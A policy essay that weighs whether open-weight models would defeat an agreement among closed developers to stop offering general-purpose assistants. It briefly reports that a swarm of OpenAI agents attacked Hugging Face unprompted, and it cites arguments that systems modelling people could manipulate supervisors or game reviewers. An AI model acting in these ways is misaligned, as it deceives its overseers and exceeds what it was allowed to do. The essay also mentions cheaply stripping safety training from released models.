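# Open-weight AI models and agreements to withhold general-purpose assistants

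## What the agreement would forbid and what open weights are

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. The best-known assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. Under some proposals for safer AI, the leading closed developers would stop offering general-purpose assistants, which converse with people and help with any kind of request, and would build only technical or scientific systems. Critics object that anyone can already download a capable assistant, so the developers would lose their customers without much changing what the public can do with AI.

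### The agreement and the reasons for it

No restriction agreement exists, but in one the closed developers would promise one another not to offer general-purpose assistants, such as a chatbot that can draft a letter, explain a tax form and talk a user through a quarrel with a neighbour. They could still sell systems that prove theorems, design proteins or check code against a specification.

The usual starting point for the reasons is *Thoughts on Human Models*, a short essay by the alignment researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). They use "human model" to mean any model that a system learns from expressions of human preference (stated wishes, observed behaviour, approval) or that imitates some other part of human thinking. Their main worry is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose engineers have an AI system design a city's transit network, try it on invented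 city data, and find that the designs look sensible. If the system has learned what people approve of, a design may look good to the engineers because it matches what people approve of, so their judgement is weaker evidence that the design is good.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let G stand for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the reviewers". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

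Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.9. A system that knows what reviewers like might get 60% of its bad designs through, which would lower the probability to 0.6 even though the reviewers judge as before. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject odd designs and then debug the system are also selecting, slowly, for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside a system when it optimises against a model of people.

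They also argue that a system that pursues the wrong goal without limit because of a bug seems less dangerous if that goal is solving puzzles than if it is the opposite of what people want. A good psychological model of people also makes it easier for a system to hide what it is doing or manipulate its supervisors, and a system that cares about human values gives hostile outsiders something to threaten. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might come to contain agent-like parts with aims of their own. They expect this last possibility to add only a little risk.

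Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has drawbacks. People find assistants useful largely because assistants can work out what a vague request means, and nobody knows how to automate that without modelling the person asking. Even a transit design problem contains information about the people who will ride the trains. Some tasks may also go best when a system copies human thinking. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive, and they mainly ask for more research on safe systems that lack human models.

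Later proposals narrow AI in different ways. Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", one of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), comes closest to the agreement. Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems and use transparency tools to confirm that it is not reasoning about anything else. Bengio and colleagues instead want to prevent goal-directedness, which they list as a key property of an agent, along with intelligence and the ability to act in the world. Their "Scientist AI", set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), pairs a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, with an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. *AI and World Models* (2026) extends the idea to an "Engineer AI" that can only design engineering devices, such as computer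 programs, each with a tractable theory of how it works.

Not all of these designs would clearly be permitted. Scientist AI answers questions, and if it answered any question from any member of the public, it would look much like an assistant. Engineer AI needs a component for discussing with its user what the device should do. A workable agreement would have to distinguish conversation that serves a technical task from conversation about anything, and drafters would find many cases in between.

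A second mismatch is that Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons apply to any system that contains a human model, whether or not a company sells it as an assistant. They note that an AI trained on human text and video is more likely to develop such a model than one trained in a computer-generated environment. A coding system built from a large language model has learned from a great deal of human text. An agreement that governs only what developers offer would therefore provide only part of the safety Kumar and Garrabrant want, unless the developers also changed how they train the technical systems they keep.

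### The pacing proposals of 2026

The proposals that leading companies and their staff have made in 2026 concern the speed and safety of development, and none would take assistants off the market. On July 28 employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time). The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signers; the figure had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz stresses that the signers want the means to slow down later and do not call for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the wording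 careful and slightly vague.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps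 to pace AI development* that he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared in November. It outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In it, Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed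 limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of humans.

Six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that those three companies also plan their own safety standards body. These efforts show that rival developers can agree on something, but an agreement to withdraw a whole product would be a much larger step and would face a legal obstacle. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on pace are legally challenging and will need government support. A pact among competitors to stop selling their most popular service would probably need that support even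 more.

### How open weights work

A language model is a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program's general design is usually public, so the weights are the part worth guarding. To release the weights, a developer uploads them to a site such as Hugging Face, along with a description of the model's structure, the table that converts text into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word) and a licence. The developer usually withholds the training data and much of the training code. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

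Amazon's Ergo, a model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.2 terabytes, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives 2.22 terabytes for the full-precision download. Amazon also publishes versions that store each parameter less precisely, at 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes. The smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors and the largest needs 16, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

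Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and one block that all tokens share. Each token passes through the shared block and eight of the experts, so it uses only 55 billion parameters. This design saves computation but not memory, because the machine must keep all the experts ready. Such a model needs too much memory for a home computer.

Turning the files into an assistant takes a few more steps. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, continues whatever text it receives. Further training on sample conversations and graded answers makes it follow instructions. This is the hardest step, and most developers publish weights that have already had this training. The user then loads the files with free serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, connects a chat window, and writes a standing instruction that sets the assistant's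 role. Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further on their own examples, for example to adapt a model to a hospital's records or to remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

Individuals run the smaller open-weight models on laptops and desktop computers. Firms with the money run large ones on their own servers or on rented processors. Everyone else can use a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. Amazon itself hosts Ergo and charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to eTeknix. A host's customers use an open-weight assistant much as they would a closed one, through a web page or an app, and are billed for it. They need no processors of their own and may not know which model they are using.

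A closed developer can withdraw or restrict its models. In 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns, as Fortune reports. Nobody can withdraw published weights, because existing copies still work if the developer deletes the files, and any holder can upload them again. A new licence for the next version does not affect copies of the last one. A government could order hosts within its reach to stop serving a model, which would remove the easiest way to get it, but firms and individuals with copies could keep using them. Published weights therefore set an open-weight floor, the capability available to anyone from downloaded weights whatever closed developers do, which rises when someone releases a better model and does not fall.

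### The open-weight models of late 2026

Several developers have published very large models since the summer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), and released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, and calls it the largest model ever released for public download. That source is a blog written by an AI system, so its figures deserve some caution. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, which has about 1 trillion parameters, on October 29, after three weeks of extra training that raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral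 releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

Amazon then released Ergo, which Mint describes as the company's first frontier-class model with downloadable weights. In Amazon's own tests, it ranks first among US open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on three. Although Amazon built Ergo for software engineering, which a restriction agreement would seem to allow, its demonstrations include sorting customer support email, and its licence lets buyers adapt the model commercially.

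Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, supply a large share of open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country, according to Hugging Face data that Guangming Online cites from the state news agency Xinhua. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a host with a million customers. Even so, a pact among American companies would leave out many of the developers whose models people already download.

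If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a restriction agreement tomorrow, the students, programmers, small businesses and lonely people who use their assistants would still want an assistant. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo would still be on thousands of machines, and hosts would still sell access to the models by the token. Some users might find these models as good as the assistants they had lost. Others might find them a year behind, or too much trouble, and go without. Who would serve the users that the closed developers turned away, and how well?

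## The case that downloadable models defeat the agreement

Critics of a restriction agreement expect the companies that host open-weight models to serve most of those users. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People would still want general-purpose assistants after the closed developers stopped offering them.
2. Open-weight models can already replace those assistants for most purposes.
3. No signatory controls the open-weight models, so no signatory can withdraw them.
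4. Many companies can host the same weights, and competition among them holds the price near the cost of computing.
5. An agreement would therefore move most use to other suppliers and end little of it.

Two further claims strengthen the argument. The first is that users would move to suppliers with weaker safeguards, so the agreement could do harm. The second is that signatories would notice they had given up their customers for little and start selling assistants again.

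### Demand, substitutes and price

The agreement would bind only sellers, so most of the demand would remain. Some use would stop, because many people use an assistant only when one appears in their phone or office software. The critics and their opponents disagree mainly about how much use would stop.

*The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, a summer 2026 essay from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, puts the critics' view on substitutes well. The firm has a stake in the question because it backs start-ups that depend on cheap models, and the essay was arguing against a reported plan to ban Chinese models in the United States. Its account of substitution also applies to a restriction agreement. Software developers now build systems from several models, choosing one for each step and paying for the best model only where the job depends on it. As the next-best models improve,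 fewer jobs need the best one, so the most capable models keep the hardest work but lose most of the total.

As a small example, the essay also describes how Hugging Face tried to investigate a breach with closed American frontier models. The models blocked parts of the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open Chinese model on its own servers instead. Few users could do this themselves, since Hugging Face's whole business is open models, but a hosting company can do the technical work for them.

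The claim about control is the hardest to dispute, since nobody can withdraw published weights. Foundation Capital adds that the US government can decide which models American companies distribute, buy or support, but cannot stop Chinese laboratories from releasing theirs. Private companies that sign a pact have less power than the government. OpenAI and Google, both likely signatories, have themselves released open-weight models, GPT-OSS and Gemma.

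The claim about price depends on competition between hosts. If a host's machine costs $40 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour (both figures invented), each million tokens costs the host $2. If the host charges $6, a rival can offer the same model at $5, and the rivals can keep undercutting one another until the price is a little above $2. A closed developer has no rival selling the same model, so it can charge whatever its customers will pay. This competition is possible only where the licence lets other companies host the model.

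Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives the best-known example. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. R1's efficient design explains part of the difference, but the published weights also meant that no single vendor could set the price, so it could not rise far above the cost of renting processors.

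Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above several slightly weaker models. That price does not test the claim about competition, because Moonshot set it before publishing the weights, when nobody else could host the model. K3 does show that computing can itself be expensive, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses many tokens to reach an answer. Taboga reports that running a standard set of benchmarks cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. Users who lost a closed assistant might therefore find that the cheaper open-weight models are somewhat less capable and that the most capable one saves them little money.

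### Weaker safeguards and defection

A closed developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close an account and correct a fault for all users at once. Foundation Capital, which favours open weights, concedes that the use of a released model is harder to monitor. Removing a released model's safeguards can also be cheap. Researchers reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

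Hosts can add their own filters and monitoring. A large company such as Amazon has a reputation to protect, but a small host that competes on price has less reason to spend money on safeguards. Users banned by one host can go to another or download the model. The people most likely to end up with no safeguards are those who want none, and many of them may have already left the closed assistants.

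The prediction that signatories would defect depends on their incentives. Each would lose sales from the first day. If most users moved to open-weight hosts, the agreement would do less for safety while the lost sales stayed the same, and investors would question the sacrifice. The first company to return to the market would find customers waiting and few closed competitors. It might not need to break its promise openly, because a coding product that also answers questions about divorce law would win back many of the same users. Opponents of a national pause on AI make a similar argument about countries. They say research would move to places with looser rules, and progress there would limit how long the pause could last.

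### How much use would disappear

Economists who study climate policy use the word leakage for emissions that move abroad when one country taxes carbon. The same idea gives the size of the effect here. Let T be total use of AI models, C the use that the signatories give up, and L the leakage, which is the share of C that moves to open-weight models. After the agreement takes effect, total use is T − C + L × C. The fall, as a share of the original total, is

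C(1 − L) / T = closed share × (1 − leakage).

The worked example below depends on closed models' share of AI use. Taboga estimates this share from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its tokens in the week beginning January 19, 2026, and 23% in the week beginning July 20. A later section examines the OpenRouter data. The example's leakage figures are assumptions, because no agreement to withhold general-purpose assistants has ever existed.

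| Assumed leakage | Fall in total use at a 62% closed share (January 2026) | Fall in total use at a 23% closed share (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 23% |
| 50% | 31% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

At 80% leakage, an agreement in January would have cut use of the marketplace by about an eighth, and one in July by less than a twentieth. The critics' case grew stronger in those six months, even if users' willingness to switch did not change, because the signatories' share of use had shrunk.

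At 80% leakage, the agreement would have removed 0.9 trillion of the roughly 7.5 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the January week, and 2.6 trillion of the roughly 58 trillion it handled in the July week. The July loss is a smaller percentage but nearly three times as many tokens. Growth would soon have hidden either loss. Traffic rose by about 8% a week over that half-year, and at that pace the marketplace would have made up July's 4.6% fall in about four days. Such growth probably won't last, but while it does, a pact among a few companies would barely show in the totals.

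The figures also affect how plausible the 80% assumption is. To absorb that much, the other suppliers on OpenRouter would have had to more than double their output in January, but increase it by only about 24% in July. Even the July increase would be demanding. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions shortly after K3's release because it could not meet demand.

The data limit what the example can prove. Taboga counts everything outside the four companies' closed models as "open and other", and some of the 77% of July traffic in that category went to closed models from other developers. If those developers stayed out of the agreement, they would take some of the displaced users, and total use would fall by less than the formula gives. If 80% of the displaced use moved to open-weight models and another 10% to closed models from companies that had not signed, total use in July would fall by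 2.3% instead of 4.6%.

The 23% also overstates what signatories would give up. The agreement would let them keep selling technical systems. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, and Foundation Capital describes their use as shifting from simple chat to reasoning, coding and agentic work. Only the general-purpose part of their traffic would have to move or stop.

The estimated reduction in use is probably larger for consumer apps. Most people who use ChatGPT do so through OpenAI's own app rather than OpenRouter, where changing models is relatively easy. They would lose their chat history and familiar settings if they switched. Their closed share is probably higher and their leakage lower. With an invented closed share of 90% and leakage of 50%, total use would fall by 45%. The estimate can be almost nothing or almost half, depending on which users one counts, so the formula is mainly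 useful for showing which two numbers the critics need to establish.

A fall in total use could still leave the public worse off if the remaining use were more dangerous. Suppose each token of closed use causes harm a on average and each token of open-weight use causes harm b. The use that the signatories give up caused harm C × a before the agreement, and the part that moves to open-weight models causes harm L × C × b afterwards. Harm therefore rises if b/a is greater than 1/L. At 80% leakage, the agreement would increase harm if open-weight use were more than 1.25 times as harmful per token. At 50% leakage, it would have to be more than twice as harmful. The comparison suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It doesn't cover the worries that Kumar and Garrabrant raised about systems that model people, because those concern what the most capable systems contain.

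### The US export rule of January 2025

The US government once put a version of the critics' reasoning into law. On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, brought its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) into effect. It set new limits on AI chip exports and the first US export control on model weights. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

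The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Exporting their weights required a licence, and for most destinations BIS would presume against granting one. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories were exempt from the licence requirement if they met security conditions. BIS explained that one theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that the spread of copies would then be almost impossible to stop.

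BIS left out models trained with fewer operations because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models, so a control would have no effect. It left out published weights altogether. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), likewise state that they do not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. As a result, a developer might need a licence to send a model to a single foreign customer but could publish the same model to the whole world without one.

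BIS defended the exemption by arguing that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks. Open weights let small research groups study safety and let small firms build products such as translation software. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

The exemption closest to the critics' argument covered closed models that were weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that anyone with bad intentions could download the better model, and so would have "no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". An exporter first identified the most advanced published model by its combined score on widely used benchmarks, then worked out how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model using the most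 efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. Under the rule, this number should not fall as training methods improved, because a model that was exempt one year might then need a licence the next.

Suppose, with invented figures, that matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then need no licence, although it was over the original threshold, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 still would. Each stronger open-weight release would raise the cutoff, so BIS would only ever have controlled closed models above the open-weight level.

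For assistants, this reasoning supports the critics only up to that floor. If the public can download something better than the assistant a company withholds, withholding it doesn't keep any capability from anyone. Above the floor, BIS thought that control was worthwhile even though it expected powerful foreign models to keep arriving and to make controls on "general purpose models behind the frontier ineffective". Delay would give experts time to understand each generation of models and prepare defences before the strongest weights spread.

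The comparison has a limit, because BIS was thinking about hostile states and terrorists, who care mostly about what a model can do and will put up with trouble to get it. An ordinary person choosing an assistant also cares whether it is easy to find, pleasant to use and already on their phone, so a better model on a download site may be no substitute. BIS also wanted to keep the weights in the United States but did not object to the public having assistants, and it placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used American models through apps or paid connections.

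The rule was never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct. The Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries. Neither objection concerned open weights, so the rescission is not evidence for or against the reasoning behind the exemption.

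### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI has twice held back a model, and both times others then published something similar. In each case it acted alone and was limiting a new product that few people had used, whereas a restriction agreement would have several companies withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people rely on. The two cases are still the closest precedents for how soon a substitute appears and whether the developer then lifts its own limits.

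In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It published only a version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and planned to decide whether to release the full model after seeing how people used the smaller ones.

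*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this staged release worked because OpenAI controlled access to the weights, but OpenAI controlled only its own weights. In August 2019, about six months after the announcement and within days of the release of the 774-million-parameter version, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters.

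Another replicator, Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own version and would publish it. After discussions with OpenAI and others he decided not to, partly to support a habit of caution among developers. His model was also weaker than the original. His decision did not bind anyone else, and the critics argue that an agreement likewise cannot bind developers outside it.

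OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on November 5, 2019. The timing fits the claim that a developer stops withholding a model once a substitute exists, but OpenAI gave a different account. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its original plan in order to complete a test of staged release. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had been releasing larger versions since May, so the replication probably made the last step easier without being the reason for it. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have withheld the model longer if it had found serious misuse and no copies had existed.

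OpenAI's release of GPT-3 fits the critics' prediction less well. In 2020 it offered the model, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, only through a paid service, and it has never published the weights. BLOOM, a downloadable model of about the same size from an international research collaboration, did not appear until July 2022. OpenAI still thought withholding weights was worthwhile after others had replicated GPT-2, and copying had become more expensive. Costs have kept rising. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the base model under R1. That figure leaves out earlier research, and Taboga notes that outside analysts have doubted it. Two graduates with cloud credits could no longer replicate a leading model, as happened in 2019, although well-funded companies in several countries can.

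The second case began on April 6, 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list, kept the weights private, and restricted violent, sexual and political images and the likenesses of real people. Four and a half months later, on August 22, the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with academic researchers in Munich and the company Runway. Anyone with a good home graphics card could run it. Users could switch off its filter for sexual images by editing a few lines of code, and some soon made sexual images and fake pictures of celebrities. Within days of the release, people who wanted images that DALL-E 2 blocked had moved to a model with weaker safeguards.

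OpenAI loosened its own limits soon afterwards. In September 2022 it allowed users to upload and edit pictures containing faces, and on September 28, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, it dropped the waiting list. It attributed these changes to better safety filters and lessons from early users. Competition very likely played a part, but the dates do not show that Stable Diffusion was the cause. OpenAI had begun inviting a million people from the waiting list in July, a month before the open release, when Midjourney, a closed rival, had just opened to the public. OpenAI also limited its changes to access. It kept its filters on DALL-E 2 and never published the weights.

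## The case that restraint still matters

OpenAI's limits on GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 did not last, but they delayed full public access for several months. A defender of a restriction agreement can accept most of what the critics say about hosts and prices and still think a delay like that worth having. Whether it is depends on what the signatories want, and they could have any of four purposes:

- keeping models of humans out of the most capable systems
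- slowing the public's access to more capable assistants
- gaining time for laws, defences and research
- ending the mass use of AI that talks with people

The hardest case for the agreement is full leakage, in which every user the signatories turn away moves to an open-weight model. The agreement would then not end mass use, but it could still partly serve its other purposes if those models are weaker than the signatories' best systems.

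### Keeping human models out of the most capable systems

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy and used to sit on OpenAI's board, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers a particular skill, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any past level falls quickly. If a level cost $1 billion to reach this year and the cost fell by two-thirds every year (invented figures), a developer could reach it for about $37 million three years later. More and more developers can therefore build a model with a given skill, even though only a few companies can work at the frontier.

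*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a formal model to describe how AI capabilities spread. More efficient training lets more developers reach a given capability, and it also lets the developers with the largest budgets reach greater capabilities for the same money. The largest investors are therefore likely to discover dangerous capabilities first, and others acquire them later.

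One purpose of an agreement to withhold general-purpose assistants is to keep human models out of the most capable AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a powerful system that has learned what its reviewers like. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for an open-weight chatbot does not teach a signatory's protein designer what reviewers like. Even if every customer switched, the agreement would still serve this purpose as long as the open-weight chatbots stayed well behind the most capable systems.

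The signatories themselves could still defeat the agreement by training their technical systems on human text as before or by keeping a general assistant for their own staff. *America First*, a blog post on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, points out that releasing new capabilities more slowly need not slow a company's internal progress nearly as much. Its author sees this as an advantage because American companies would keep their lead. For Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose it is a loophole, because the kind of system they worry about would still exist and the company's engineers would rely on it.

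### Slowing public access

Under full leakage, the public would use the best open-weight model instead of the best closed one. Suppose, for illustration, that the best closed models gain 12 points a year on some test and open-weight models trail them by six months. The public's best assistant would always be 6 points weaker, but it would still improve by 12 points a year. The agreement would delay access to each new skill by six months without slowing the rate of improvement, unless the open-weight developers themselves slowed down.

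As with the BIS export rule, the delay would apply only to skills that open-weight models don't already have, so an agreement signed today would do little about scam emails.

Such delays also have drawbacks, as staged releases have shown. Anthropic has given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model it considers too risky for general release. An article in Lawfare treats this kind of managed access as a way to gain time, but warns that it holds back beneficial uses, some lifesaving, and makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about the model. It also sharply divides people with the technology from those without it. Under full leakage these drawbacks would shrink along with the benefit, because the public would lose only the difference between the closed model and the open-weight one.

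### Gaining time to prepare

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security and building the newest models' abilities into defensive software. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

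Toner favours "precautionary friction", in which developers keep new frontier models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. She does not propose a restriction agreement. She opposes indefinite attempts to stop a skill from spreading, because enforcement would become more invasive and less effective as the skill became cheaper.

Much of that buffer already exists, because closed developers keep their weights private and train their assistants to refuse dangerous requests. The agreement would add protection only where those refusals fail, or where the harm comes from requests that look innocent, such as a romance scammer asking for help with a love letter.

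Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making systems pursue the goals their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers had too little to study. His argument only partly supports a restriction agreement, because he wants to delay the building of more capable models, while the agreement would delay the public's use of them and let companies build technical systems as fast as they liked.

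Scott Alexander described a similar idea, the "surgical pause", in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. The leading developers would pause just before AI became dangerous, when they had the most advanced systems to study. The pause would be slightly shorter than their lead over their rivals, so if the rivals were two years behind, it could last almost two years. If developers withheld assistants in this way, the limit would be how far open-weight models lagged behind theirs.

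A short lag might not be enough. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help attackers quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while building defenses would take years even in the best case. Toner also concedes that the lag may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she does not claim that it would protect anyone from an AI system that escapes human control.

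The buffer also depends on someone seeing the danger before it spreads. Toner measures it from the point when people can clearly forecast a capability, and companies' tests of their own new models are one source of such forecasts. If the signatories stopped building general-purpose systems, the first model able to talk a bank employee into a fraudulent transfer might be one that anyone could download. To gain time, they would have to keep building and testing such systems in private. Some of their most capable systems would then contain human models again, so an agreement could not fully serve both purposes, gaining time and keeping human models out.

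Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that many safety measures make society more fragile because, if they fail, they fail all at once. When weak models spread, people can build defences that improve as the models do. Leakage would preserve some of that practice, since open-weight assistants would keep improving in public view. The danger would come if the agreement collapsed after several years and the signatories released everything they had built in the meantime. Alexander describes a similar risk for a pause in training, since hardware would keep improving and AI could advance in one large jump when the pause ended.

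### Ending mass use

Some people object to the conversations themselves. They worry that users confide in a product instead of a friend, or stop practising skills that the assistant performs for them. A model can have these effects without being at the frontier. In Toner's terms, ending mass use is a fixed-capability target, and open-weight models reached the relevant level some time ago, so their lag behind the frontier gives no protection. Under full leakage, where every user switches to an open-weight model, an agreement would not reduce these effects at all, so people who support one for this reason have to argue that many users would not switch.

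The best argument for the agreement is that most people use whatever assistant their phone, browser or office software offers. The agreement would remove assistants from places where people come across them without looking, such as a search page or the side panel of a word processor. A student who has never heard of Hugging Face would lose the button that offers to write the essay. Anyone determined to have an assistant could still find a host for an open-weight model, but would have to know that hosts exist, choose one and open an account. Toner uses "friction" to discuss the spread of dangerous skills, but a few extra steps may matter more to a casual user than to an attacker.

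Companies behave as if defaults matter. Evidence in the US antitrust case against Google showed that the company paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Users could change the setting in a minute or two, so Google evidently expected that most would not. The comparison with assistants is imperfect, because people who rely on an assistant for their work have a stronger reason to replace one that disappears than most people have to change search engines.

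The argument also depends on no other company replacing the withheld assistants. A phone maker that had not signed could connect its assistant button to a hosted open-weight model, and users might barely notice the change. An agreement meant to end mass use would therefore need signatures from the companies that control phones, browsers and office software, as well as those that train models. Google does both, so its participation would remove more default assistants than OpenAI's.

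If some users did give up assistants, the agreement would have partly succeeded. Two participants in the debate that Alexander summarised disagreed about the value of partial success. Nora Belrose thought that most treaties like those needed to pause AI fail, and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they miss their aims, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. The ozone comparison makes the agreement look somewhat more promising than it is, because a factory has to make more of a banned chemical for every use, while a host can copy a model's weights at almost no cost.

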